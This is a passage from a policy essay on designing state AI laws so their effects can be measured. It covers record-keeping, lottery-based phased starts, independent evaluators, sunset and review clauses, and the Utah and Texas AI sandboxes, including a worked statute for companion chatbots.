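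Colorado's act does require developers to keep version identifiers and change logs, which would help an evaluator see whether a tool changed in the same month as the law. The act's abandoned predecessor would also have required yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and those could have given evaluators a regular document on each high-risk system.

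A statute should also require the agency to publish the date on which it began to enforce each duty, because that date may differ from the official start date. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the old act or any law amending it until the attorney general had finished the rules and the court had ruled on x.AI's lawsuit. An evaluator of the Colorado law therefore cannot yet know which date to use.

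Incident counts are misleading without a measure of how much people use the model, and collecting one would add a single line to a form. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's four items for incident reports, none of which covers use. Companies already count use for billing. They would object that the figures reveal their market share, but an agency could keep the figures confidential and publish only incident rates.

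States that have similar laws and want to learn from one another should use the same forms and definitions, even if they disagree about the duties. They need some differences in duties to have something to compare, and they can make the comparison only if their measurements match. *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) describes a system of government in which local bodies choose their own solutions while regional and national bodies require them to share what they learn.

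Illinois has taken a small step towards comparable data by requiring large frontier developers to publish their summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Wilson Sonsini points out that neither California nor New York requires this. But the act doesn't specify the format, so two developers could both comply and still publish files that no program can compare. A shared template could fix that with a few named fields, such as model version, test, score and date. The drawback is that a state that wants to add a field has to persuade the other states to add it too, or its data will no longer match theirs.

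### Starting by lottery

Most laws start for everyone on the same day. Illinois phases in its duties, some in 2027 and others in 2028, but each duty starts for every company at the same time. Legislatures that give some companies more time usually choose the small ones, so an evaluator can't separate the effect of the law from the difference between small and large companies.

Assigning start dates by lottery avoids both problems. Suppose a state requires employers that screen applicants with software to offer a human review on request. It randomly picks 300 of the 600 covered employers to start this January, and the other 300 start next January. During the first year, researchers posing as rejected applicants ask every employer for a review. If 42% of the early group provide one and 30% of the late group do, the requirement raised the share of employers providing reviews by an estimated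 12 percentage points.

This comparison doesn't require other states or an assumption of parallel trends. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, even in unmeasured ways, and new models, news stories and recessions reach both. With 300 employers in each group, the study would detect a true effect of this size about 87% of the time. A comparison of states whose laws start on a single date would detect it far less often, because each state counts as one unit.

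Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argue in *Randomizing Law* that governments should test many more laws by random assignment. They compare ordinary policy evaluation to a drug study in which the patients choose whether to take the medicine or the placebo. They recommend randomizing the smallest unit that keeps interaction between the groups to a minimum. For example, drivers share the road and affect each other's driving, so a lottery on speed limits should assign limits to whole towns or counties rather than to individual drivers.

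AI vendors create the same problem. If all 600 employers buy from 20 vendors, and each vendor adds the review feature for all its customers as soon as one of them needs it, the late group will get it early and the estimate will shrink towards zero. The state would have to hold the lottery among vendors instead of employers, which leaves 20 units instead of 600. A lottery among frontier developers would be nearly useless because there are only a handful of them.

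A state can most easily run a lottery among its own agencies, since it already controls when each one adopts a new practice. With eight agencies, there are 70 ways to choose the four that go first. That is enough for a test at the 5% significance level, but the test would detect only a large and consistent effect.

Abramowicz and colleagues describe a federal precedent that involved private companies. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a test of its limits on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. It sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000 index by exchange and trading volume and exempted every third one from the limits, without giving the companies a choice. This was close to a lottery, and the sorting gave both groups a similar mix of heavily and lightly traded stocks. A state could likewise sort employers by size before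 drawing lots.

The two sets of stocks traded under different rules from May 2005 to August 2007. The limits reduced short selling by about 8% and made no difference to the gap between buying and selling prices. These results weakened the more extreme claims on both sides, but defenders could still argue that the limits would help in a crash, which the trial hadn't tested. A lottery over AI duties would likewise fail to test whether those duties help prevent rare catastrophes.

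Companies may not bother to change their behaviour for a rule that will soon lapse, so a temporary experiment can underestimate the effect of a permanent law. Phased starts largely avoid this, since every company knows the duty will be permanent. They also limit the waste if the duty turns out to be useless, because half the companies may not yet have paid for it. But the comparison ends when the late group starts, so the lottery can measure only the duty's effect in its first year.

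### Unequal treatment, delay and gaming

For a year, an applicant rejected by one firm could demand a human review, while an applicant rejected by another could not. American courts have accepted this kind of unequal treatment at least once. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court rejected an equal-protection challenge to a welfare experiment in New York. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that the Constitution doesn't leave a state only the choice "to do nothing or plunge into statewide action". The state needed a rational reason to treat people differently, and finding out whether a programme works was one. Judges tend to dislike decisions made by chance, and New York removed a judge from office for setting a jail sentence by tossing a coin, so other courts could decide differently.

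The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected on moral grounds to what he called checkerboard statutes, such as a law that banned abortion only for women born in even years. He argued that a legislature that passes one endorses a principle for half the population and rejects it for the other half. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a single principle, the need for information, justifies both halves of an experiment, and everyone has the same chance in the draw. Making the late group wait is therefore justified only while the legislature doesn't know whether the duty helps.

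The most serious objection is that people go without protection from the companies that start late. If a duty prevents 20 serious harms a year, starting half the companies a year late allows about 10 of them. But legislatures routinely give all companies a year or more to prepare, and a one-year delay for every company would allow all 20. A lottery that starts half the companies before the ordinary date would therefore reduce harm. Agencies with few staff can't check every company at once anyway. Colorado's fiscal note, for example, provides for 0.4 of a lawyer for one year, to write the rules.

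An evaluator can also check the results halfway and recommend that everyone start complying immediately if the benefit is already clear. Checking twice at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%, so the early check needs a stricter threshold. When the evidence for a duty is strong from the outset, the state shouldn't hold a lottery. Abramowicz and colleagues give the example of parachutes, which nobody should test by lottery.

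Companies could try to game the draw. One might split itself in two so that its riskiest product gets the later date, or move out of the state after drawing the early one. The state can finalize the list of companies before the draw, give affiliates the same date, and analyze every company in its assigned group even if it later leaves or complies early. An early company might also comply badly to make the law look useless, but one employer among 300 can't move the average much. Bad compliance is a bigger risk when a few large vendors make up most of the market.

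### An evaluator with money and access

An agency that enforces a law is a poor judge of whether it works, as the state audit of New York City's hiring law suggests. A legislature can instead appoint a university or its own research office to evaluate the law, but that evaluator needs legal access to confidential records.

Illinois exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and unredacted audits from its public-records law. The state's emergency agency and attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", so a legislative research office could probably see them, but a private university probably couldn't. The state's AI act restricts the assessments of internal use to staff who need to know.

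The company's own auditor sees much more, but the company may ban note-taking and copying. Such a ban might suit an auditor checking compliance, but an evaluator has to take figures away to analyse them. The statute should let evaluators do this, with penalties for leaks.

Illinois also has a promising way to fund evaluation, because its act requires each large developer to pay a share of the cost of administering the act. If an evaluation cost $600,000 and six companies split it equally, each would pay $100,000, or 0.02% of the minimum revenue at which the law applies. But the act doesn't mention evaluation, so a company could dispute the charge. A statute should list evaluation among the costs the fee covers.

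The statute should require the evaluator to publish by a fixed date, whatever the result, without the agency's approval. Otherwise the agency can withhold a result that embarrasses it, or lobbyists can delay publication. Companies could have 30 days to request the removal of trade secrets, which is about the time Illinois allows for publishing a redacted audit.

The statute should also require the evaluator to register an analysis plan, naming the comparison group, the weights and the main regression, before any outcome data arrive. Gun-law researchers have reached opposite estimates from nearly the same data, and a registered plan would have stopped anyone from choosing among them afterwards. Registration would also make the study less flexible, which matters because AI products change quickly. The statute can therefore allow dated amendments, provided the evaluator files them before seeing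 any results by group.

| Feature | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome and target | No | No | No | Agreement among supporters |
| Records from before the start | No | No | No | Storage, and a duty that binds at signing |
| Measure of use | No | No | No | Protecting sales data |
| Shared forms | Same incident items as Illinois | Same, plus machine-readable risk summaries | No | Slower changes to the form |
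| Phased start | No | By duty, with one date for all companies | No | Later protection for some people |
| Independent evaluator | No | No, only an auditor for each company | No | Probably hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Registered analysis plan | No | No | No | Less room to adapt |

### Washington's cannabis reports

American voters have already passed a law that required and funded its own evaluation. In November 2012, Washington State legalised cannabis for adults through Initiative 502. Its evaluation clause, now in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 69.50.550 Cost-benefit evaluations*, required the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, the legislature's research body, to weigh the law's costs and benefits in reports due in September of 2015, 2017, 2022 and 2032. The reports had to cover public health, public safety, cannabis use, criminal justice, the economy, and the state's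 costs and revenues.

Every three months, the initiative also set aside $50,000 of the new cannabis revenue for the evaluation and $125,000 for a survey of young people's health, so the institute didn't have to ask a new legislature for funds each time a report was due.

The 2015 report set out the evaluation plan after legal sales had begun and two years before the first results. The 2017 report, the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *I-502 Evaluation and Benefit-Cost Analysis*, covered only part of the list, mainly substance use, treatment admissions and drug-related crime. A news account on UNGASS on Drugs reported that neither young people's use nor admissions for cannabis abuse had increased, and that broader conclusions would need more study.

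Part of that report compared counties with more and fewer legal sales, and some results were odd. In a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Washington State Data On Marijuana Use Following Enactment of I-502*, the researchers reported that cigarette smokers in counties with higher sales were less likely to have used cannabis in the past month, which they called "particularly difficult to explain". This may have been chance, or it may reflect differences between the counties, since nobody had assigned sales at random. If the state had opened shops in a random half of its counties first, the researchers could at least have ruled out the second explanation.

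According to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Cannabis Legalization Evaluation*, the institute published its third report in September 2023, a year later than the statute required. It had published a review of ten years of cannabis policy, revenue and spending that June. The last report is still due in 2032, twenty years after the vote to legalize cannabis.

The clause has therefore kept an evaluator at work for more than a decade, but it could not supply the comparison group that the initiative had failed to create. Its timetable would also be too slow for AI, because companies would replace a typical chatbot's model many times between the second and third reports.

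### A worked statute for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are apps built to act as a friend or partner over many conversations. Suppose a state bill contains two duties meant to make them handle distressed users more safely. If a user describes an immediate plan to hurt themselves, the app must give the number of a crisis line. If a user seems seriously distressed but in no immediate danger, the app must step out of character, say that it is a machine and suggest contacting a person.

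The state starts the emergency duty for everyone at once, because few people would defend withholding a crisis number for the sake of a study. The referral duty is a good candidate for a lottery because its effects are less certain. It may lead people to a friend or a doctor, but it may also make a lonely user feel rejected and stop confiding in anyone.

| Clause | Short paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The referral duty should cut the share of distressed users who report self-harm or suicidal thoughts 30 days later from 20% to 18%. |
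| Preservation | From signing on 1 March 2027, companies keep their existing safety logs and version histories until 2031. |
| Emergency duty | It applies to every account from 1 July 2027. |
| Baseline | From 1 July to 31 December 2027, apps record signs of distress but make no new referrals. |
| Referral duty | It applies to a random half of accounts from 1 January 2028 and to the rest from 1 January 2029. |
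| Data | Each month, companies report model versions and dates of change, active accounts, hours of use, and the distressed users and referrals in each group. |
| Evaluator | A public university gets confidential access to account records and may contact users for a survey. |
| Plan | The evaluator publishes its analysis plan before 1 January 2028. |
| Early check | On 1 July 2028, if the p-value is below 0.005, a benefit starts the duty for everyone and a harm suspends it. |
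| Report | The evaluator publishes by 1 March 2029, whatever the result. |
| Funding | Companies pay in proportion to hours of use in the state. |

The lottery assigns accounts rather than companies because there may be only a few dozen companies, and the results of a draw among them would depend mostly on which group the two or three largest were assigned to. Companion conversations are private, so one user's referral is unlikely to affect another user. Companies already test new features on random groups of accounts, which keeps the cost of the split low. The study compares users within one state, so it still works if a company adopts the emergency duty in every state.

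For the main analysis, the evaluator surveys each user 30 days after the app first detects distress in 2028. The app looks for distress the same way in both groups, and the early group's first referral comes only after that detection, so users entering the study should be alike in both groups. Enrolment stops on 30 November so every follow-up ends before the late group starts.

Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% with 80% power takes about 6,000 responses in each group. If one in four users responds, the evaluator has to invite about 48,000 people across the two groups. A small state may not have that many distressed users in eleven months, but a neighbouring state using the same form and lottery could supply the rest. If the legislature hoped for a fall to 16%, about 1,450 responses in each group would be enough.

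Suppose 18% of the early group and 20% of the late group report self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The estimated effect of assignment to the early group is −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3.4 to −0.6. The evaluator counts every user in the group the lottery assigned, even if the app failed to refer them. If 90% of the early group and 10% of the late group got a referral, the estimated effect of a referral is −2 / (0.9 − 0.1), or −2.5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the lottery affected users only through referrals.

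The companies run both groups in the experiment, so a company that dislikes the duty could write deliberately clumsy referrals. The evaluator can check for this by opening test accounts in both groups and reading what the app says. Some people will use two apps and be assigned to different groups, which would make the effect look smaller, so the survey should ask which apps they use.

Missing answers are a bigger worry. If referrals annoy the users who are doing worst, and those users ignore the survey, the duty will look more effective than it is. The evaluator should contact people by email, since some will have left the app, and report the response rate for each group. Users can refuse the survey, but they can't choose their start date, just as they can't with other laws. The survey team would also need a plan for helping anyone in danger, in any group.

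Abramowicz and colleagues would call the early check self-executing, because its result changes the law without another vote. They think such clauses could attract support from both sides, since each expects the evidence to favour it. The hard part is agreeing in advance on what counts as success. A referral might reduce self-harm but also drive some users to an unregulated app, so the data clause should let the evaluator see how many users leave.

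At $25 each, 12,000 completed surveys would cost $300,000, and two or three researchers for two years would probably cost even more. The total would be many times the $46,190 that Colorado set aside for its rules, and perhaps three or four times what Washington's initiative provided each year. Deaths would still be too rare for the study to compare, so the state would have to investigate them one by one.

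## Sunset, review and sandbox clauses

The invented companion chatbot statute requires the university to publish its results by 1 March 2029, but apart from the early check, it doesn't require anyone to act on them. Legislatures can add clauses that force a decision by a certain date. Four kinds are common, and they differ mostly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Clause | Who has to act | By when | If nobody acts |
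|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by passing a renewal | A fixed date | The law ends |
| Review clause | An agency or evaluator, by reporting | A fixed date | The law continues unchanged |
| Delegated updating of definitions | An agency, by changing a definition or recommending a change | Usually every year | The old definition stays |
| Regulatory sandbox | The company, by asking for more time, and the regulator, by granting it | The end of the agreement | The ordinary rule applies to the company again |

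Laws differ in how much power they delegate for later updates. California's technology department reviews the frontier law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the computing threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. An outdated definition is more likely to stay in force in California, because the legislature has to act as well as the department.

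The default matters because legislatures run out of time. Suppose 100 AI duties reach their date and 70 of them are worth keeping. The legislature decides correctly on 80% of each kind and never gets to the rest. With sunset clauses, 14 useful duties lapse, while with review clauses, 6 useless ones continue. Sunset clauses do less damage only if keeping a useless duty does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as losing a useful one. That could be true of a paperwork duty, but it's very unlikely for a duty to give suicidal users a crisis number.

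### Why put an end date on a law

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, made the general case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A temporary law ends unless its supporters win a second vote, so its opponents don't need the votes to repeal it, as they would with a permanent law. Legislators also know more at the second vote than at the first. Gersen concludes that legislatures should presume in favour of temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk, because the first vote is then most likely to rest on thin information or a recent scare. This reasoning applies well to AI, whose risks are newly recognised and not yet well understood.

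Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses, which put an end date on a rule, from experimental laws. An experimental law departs from the ordinary rules for a limited group and a limited time, so that the legislature can evaluate the result before deciding about everyone else. Unlike an end date alone, an experiment gives evaluators a possible comparison group, the people still under the ordinary rule.

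One objection to temporary laws is that companies can wait them out. Suppose a company would have to spend $100,000 on a human review system to comply, and expects $40,000 a year in fines if it doesn't. If the law lasts two years, the company expects $80,000 in fines, so it doesn't comply. If it sees an even chance of renewal for another two years, its expected fines rise to $120,000 and it complies. Compliance therefore depends partly on whether companies expect renewal. If compliance drops in the law's last year, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the requirement has stopped working or companies expect it to lapse.

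Temporary laws also lead to repeated lobbying. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that each time a temporary tax provision expires, legislators get another chance to extract support from the groups that want it renewed. Gersen is less sure that total lobbying increases, since a group should pay less for a two-year law than for a permanent one. An industry that would gain $10 million a year from blocking a legal duty has $20 million at stake in a two-year law and $100 million in a ten-year one, but it has to lobby on the two-year law five times as often.

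Renewal may instead become automatic. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research spending in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Routine renewal removes the incentive to wait for a law to expire, but it also defeats most of the purpose of an expiration date.

### Standing reviews in Texas and Colorado

Some states set end dates for agencies and programmes and review them on a schedule. In Texas, a commission of legislators and members of the public has reviewed agencies since 1977, usually every twelve years for each agency. An agency closes after a year of winding down unless the legislature continues it. Out of several hundred reviews, the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others. Most of the rest continued with amendments, which may be more useful than the closures and mergers.

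The Texas deadline also gives leverage to anyone who can block a bill. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without passing the bill to extend five agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The bill failed because it was being used as leverage in a dispute over other bills, not because anyone had concluded that Texas should stop licensing doctors. The governor had to call a special session to extend the agencies.

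Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and its calendar is a good model. A state office reviews each programme and reports by 15 October of the year before the programme ends. The legislature meets from January to May, and programmes typically end on 1 September, so legislators have the report before the session opens and the whole session to act on it.

Colorado has also let programmes lapse, including the licensing of funeral directors, which ended in 1983. For decades the lack of licensing seemed to do little harm, but the state brought it back in 2024 after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home. Licensing might not have prevented the scandal, but the case illustrates the risk of ending a rule against a rare and well-hidden harm.

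Reviewers in both states mostly study complaints, disciplinary cases, costs and testimony, and rarely estimate what would have happened without the programme. Their record is decent evidence that scheduled reviews take place and lead to amendments, but it provides little evidence about whether reviews can measure a law's effect. The reviews are also expensive. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen of the 36 states with general sunset laws had repealed or suspended them.

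### The assault-weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Owners could keep and resell existing ones. The law included both a ten-year sunset and a mandated study, which the Justice Department had to begin after 12 months, run for 18 months, and report on within 30 months of enactment.

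Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper published the first report, *Impact Evaluation of the Public Safety and Recreational Firearms Use Protection Act of 1994*, in March 1997, on schedule. Their best estimate was that the ban had reduced gun murders in 1995 by 6.7% relative to existing trends. With only one year of data after the ban, they couldn't rule out chance. They also couldn't separate the ban's effect from the effects of the rest of the 1994 crime act, or of state and local programmes that began around the same time. Manufacturers had anticipated the ban, producing more than an extra year's normal supply in 1994.

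*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72% in the places studied. But those weapons had been used in only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban, and criminals could switch to other guns. If the share fell from 5% to 2.5% and half of the affected crimes were committed with other guns instead, gun crime would fall by 1.25%. In RAND's simulations, comparisons of states usually missed even effects of about 3%.

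The limit on magazines could have mattered more, since criminals had used large ones in perhaps a fifth of gun crimes. But Americans owned about 25 million guns with large magazines when the ban began, and importers brought in nearly 5 million more old magazines by 2000. The use of large magazines in crime had not clearly declined. Koper and colleagues therefore thought it premature to judge the ban and could not credit it with any of the fall in gun violence. They expected a renewal to have a small effect, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

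In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the federal assault weapons ban to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The ban expired that September. If the law had contained a review clause instead of a sunset, the ban would have stayed in force despite the same inconclusive evidence. When a study is likely to be inconclusive, the default written into the law largely determines whether the law continues.

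The timetable was also poor. The statute required only one report, after 30 months, when there was almost nothing to measure, and none shortly before the law expired. A legislature that uses this design for AI should consider how long existing products will stay in use. For example, a rule that applies only to models released after its start date will have little effect while most people still use older ones.

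### Utah's law on studying AI

Utah is the only state to have combined a sunset clause for a general AI act and a program for learning from the act in one bill. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), or SB 149, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory" from 1 May 2024. The laboratory's purposes include evaluating the effectiveness of existing and proposed AI regulation. The office periodically chooses a learning agenda of topics to study and reports to a legislative committee before 30 November each year.

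The office also runs Utah's sandbox, in which it can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that relaxes a state rule for one company. Under the original act, an agreement lasted at most 12 months, with one 12-month extension, and had to specify the safeguards and the number and types of users. The office had to set benchmarks with the participants and assess the outcomes, and participants had to report any consumer harm immediately.

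SB 149 oddly scheduled only the chapter containing the office and the laboratory for repeal, on 1 May 2025. The duty to disclose AI use was in a different chapter and had no end date. If the legislature had not acted, Utah would have kept the disclosure rule and abolished the body responsible for finding out whether such rules work.

One year was also far too short. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour, panels and focus groups. These are useful for drafting a bill but can't measure a law's effects. The office signed its first mitigation agreement on 2 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. A 12-month agreement starting then would have run seven months past the chapter's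 sunset date.

The legislature responded with SB 332, proposed on 24 February 2025 and enacted on 25 March (AGORA, *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)*). The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) changes only the chapter's expiry date, from 1 May 2025 to 1 July 2027, and appropriates no money. It includes no findings from the first year and sets no conditions for the next two. The bill would ordinarily have taken effect on 7 May 2025, six days after the chapter expired, so it needed approval from two thirds of each house to take effect earlier. Drafters can avoid needing that vote by setting the expiry a few months after a session's bills normally take effect, as the new July date does.

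#### What the laboratory has produced

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* credits the 2024 learning agenda, on mental health, with helping to inform a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. It also credits the 2025 agenda, on how people can tell real media from fakes, with helping to inform a 2026 law on deepfakes. The current topics are health care, liability, and AI agents that act on someone's behalf. The office has mostly done research for new bills. None of these *Policy Work* entries describes an attempt to measure whether the 2024 disclosure duty changed anything, although evaluating existing regulation is one of the laboratory's purposes.

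The agreements come closer to an evaluation. The first was with ElizaChat, whose app supports the mental wellness of teenage students. The company has 30 days to fix a problem if the app strays into conversations that legally require a licensed therapist. A second, with Dentacor, concerned the diagnosis of dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it makes agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating.

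The fullest results so far seem to come from Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes out. In the second, the company checks a 10% sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and thought 69% of the referrals appropriate, so they agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases. Most of the disagreements were over referrals that the doctors considered too cautious.

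The office also reports that either the first or the second doctor found 97% of recommended renewals appropriate. A second doctor seems to have reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information. This would bias the figure upward, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. For a fair comparison, a second doctor would also have to review a random sample of the renewals that the first approved.

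The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use without a doctor's sign-off, and some arithmetic supports this objection. In a similar agreement with the company Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. The first threshold allows 4 disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass it about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% about 89% of the time, so it is a reasonable test of agreement.

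It is a much weaker test of rare, serious mistakes. Even if doctors found none in all 1,250 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.24%. At 10,000 renewals a year, that would be 24 serious mistakes.

The design also can't yet show what happens without the rule. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the phase where a doctor approves every renewal. About three months in, the office reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

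The second phase could supply the missing comparison if the office had the system send a random half of eligible renewals straight to the pharmacist and hold the other half for a doctor's approval. Researchers would compare the share of patients in each group who ran out of their medicine in the next 90 days. If direct renewal cut that share from 20% to 15%, they would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Serious injuries would again be too rare to compare.

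Sandboxes have a selection problem too. Companies volunteer, and the state picks the ones that look competent, so good results may not generalize to other companies. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* mentions about 40 new pilot proposals, enough for the state to assign start dates by lottery if several companies propose the same use.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The office kept the pilot going and later formed a working group with the board. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Stanford's Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Such changes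 are a problem for evaluation as well as safety, because results from the first version may not apply to later ones.

#### What changed in 2026

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (HB 320, 2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026, changed the parts of the chapter that produce evidence but kept the 2027 expiry.

| | SB 149 (2024) | After HB 320 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
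| Benchmarks and outcomes | The office must set and assess them with participants | No such duty |
| Consumer harm | Participants must report it immediately | Reporting depends on the agreement |
| Audits | Optional cybersecurity audits | Regular audits of every participant |
| Report to legislators | Agenda, findings, outcomes, recommendations | The same, plus a list of agreements |
| Longest agreement | 24 months | 36 months |
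| New money in the bill | None | None |

HB 320 also introduced joint interpretation agreements, in which the state clarifies how a law applies to a product without relaxing the law. An audit helps because the office no longer has to take a company's figures on trust. But an audit can verify that 91% of doctors' reviews agreed with the system without showing whether patients were better off. In practice the office still approves safety benchmarks and collects monthly reports, but a future director could drop the benchmarks without asking the legislature.

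The longer agreements should help evaluators, since a product can reach its later phases before its agreement ends. They also let a company operate under relaxed rules for three years through a series of extensions. The laboratory that supervises the sandbox is not neutral, because the law also directs it to encourage the "responsible deployment" of AI. The state has begun to address this. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported new pilots in October that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

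#### What Utah plans for 2027

On 24 November 2026 the office, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted a draft bill on clinical AI for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the bill would require a mitigation agreement for systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the specific case. Checking a sample of outputs wouldn't count as a review, so Doctronic's second phase would need an agreement. Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool they run and which patients they use it on. Those records would help evaluators in the same way as Colorado's version logs.

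The sandbox now grants temporary exceptions, but the draft would make it the only way for a whole class of products to enter the market. Under the current limits, such a product could stay in the sandbox for at most three years, and by default would then have to stop acting on its own. The chapter that creates the agreements expires on 1 July 2027, so the draft will have little effect unless legislators also renew the chapter or move the agreements elsewhere.

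Legislators will have to decide on the chapter in the session that begins in January, with little evidence. If the pilots announced in October run for a full year, they will end about three months after the chapter expires. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, but the office has apparently extended the pilot, since Nonalgorithmic described it on 1 December as still running under an agreement. Legislators could learn something from the pilot's second phase if it starts soon, but they won't learn much about the disclosure duty, whose effects nobody has measured.

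### Texas's sandbox

Texas's sandbox opened on 1 January 2026, when the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect. A company can test a system for up to 36 months, with an extension for good cause, while the state waives specified rules. The act's own prohibitions still apply. A company in Utah needs two extensions to get roughly 36 months, so Texas has fewer occasions to review the results.

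The Texas reporting duty is more specific than Utah's. Participants report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks, and what users and other affected people have said about it. The Department of Information Resources reports to the legislature every year on the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of the systems, and the changes in law it recommends. Utah leaves the content of company reports to each agreement, so the reports can fit the product but are harder to compare across companies.

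Neither state requires a comparison group. A Texas report might show that a lending tool approved 70% of applicants and drew 12 complaints, but legislators would also need the figures for similar lenders under the ordinary rules. The department could ask each participant for the same metrics from the year before its test began, and could also collect them from a few similar companies outside the sandbox.

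Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill for a federal sandbox, with waivers of up to ten years. This would suit a company that needs certainty before it invests, but a ten-year waiver would run longer than any sensible evaluation of a particular AI product and would in effect be a lasting exemption.

### Choosing the date

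A legislature that wants evidence before it decides should work out the expiry date from the evidence it needs:

time to expiry = start-up time + years of data + data lag + time to report and legislate

Start-up time is how long it takes companies to comply and the agency to begin enforcing. A power calculation gives the number of years of data needed. Data lag is the delay before incidents appear in the records. The last term covers the evaluator's analysis and one full legislative session.

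Take the earlier example of a law that halves 10 incidents a year, which needs two to three years of data. Suppose it starts on 1 January 2028:

- Companies and the agency need six months, so useful data begin in July 2028.
- Two and a half years of data take the evaluator to the end of 2030.
- Six months later, in June 2031, nearly all the reports have arrived.
- The evaluator publishes in October 2031, the legislature meets in early 2032, and the law expires on 1 July 2032.

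The total is four and a half years, or four years with two years of data and five years with three. A legislature like Texas's, whose regular sessions fall in odd-numbered years, would have to wait until 2033. By the same calculation, Utah's first sunset of 12 months left no time to collect data. A three-year federal freeze on state laws, like the one in the House draft of June 2026, would give Congress little more than a year of data before it had to decide.

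AI companies will replace their models many times in four and a half years, so part of the evidence will be out of date when it arrives. This matters more for some duties than for others. The effects of a right to human review depend mainly on how people and employers behave, so evidence from 2029 should still be useful in 2032. A rule that sets a particular safety test could be obsolete within a year, however well it worked at first.

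Giving different parts of the law different deadlines is better than shortening the sunset, which would only force a vote without evidence. An agency can update definitions every year. An evaluator can report on companies' compliance after 18 months, since that doesn't require waiting for harms. The expiry date can be set late enough for data on harm to be available. If the legislature starts a duty by lottery, the first results can arrive within about 14 months, as in the companion-chatbot statute, and the expiry date can be much earlier.

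If the law prevents only a quarter of the incidents, the evaluator needs about nine years of data and the expiry date moves to 2039, which is far too late for an AI law. The drafters should then choose a more common outcome, pool data with other states, or admit that they will have to decide without a reliable estimate.

A few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence of whether a law against catastrophes works, so no expiry date would allow enough time to judge it. An expiry date would still let opponents argue that the law could lapse because nothing had happened. A review clause suits these laws better. It would require reports on near misses and on whether developers kept their safety commitments, and the law would stay in force if the legislature did not act.

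## Whether legislatures learn from the evidence

A review clause can get a report to legislators on time, but by then they may have made up their minds. States also have little reason to pay for a good report, because most of the benefit goes to other states.

### Who pays for the lesson

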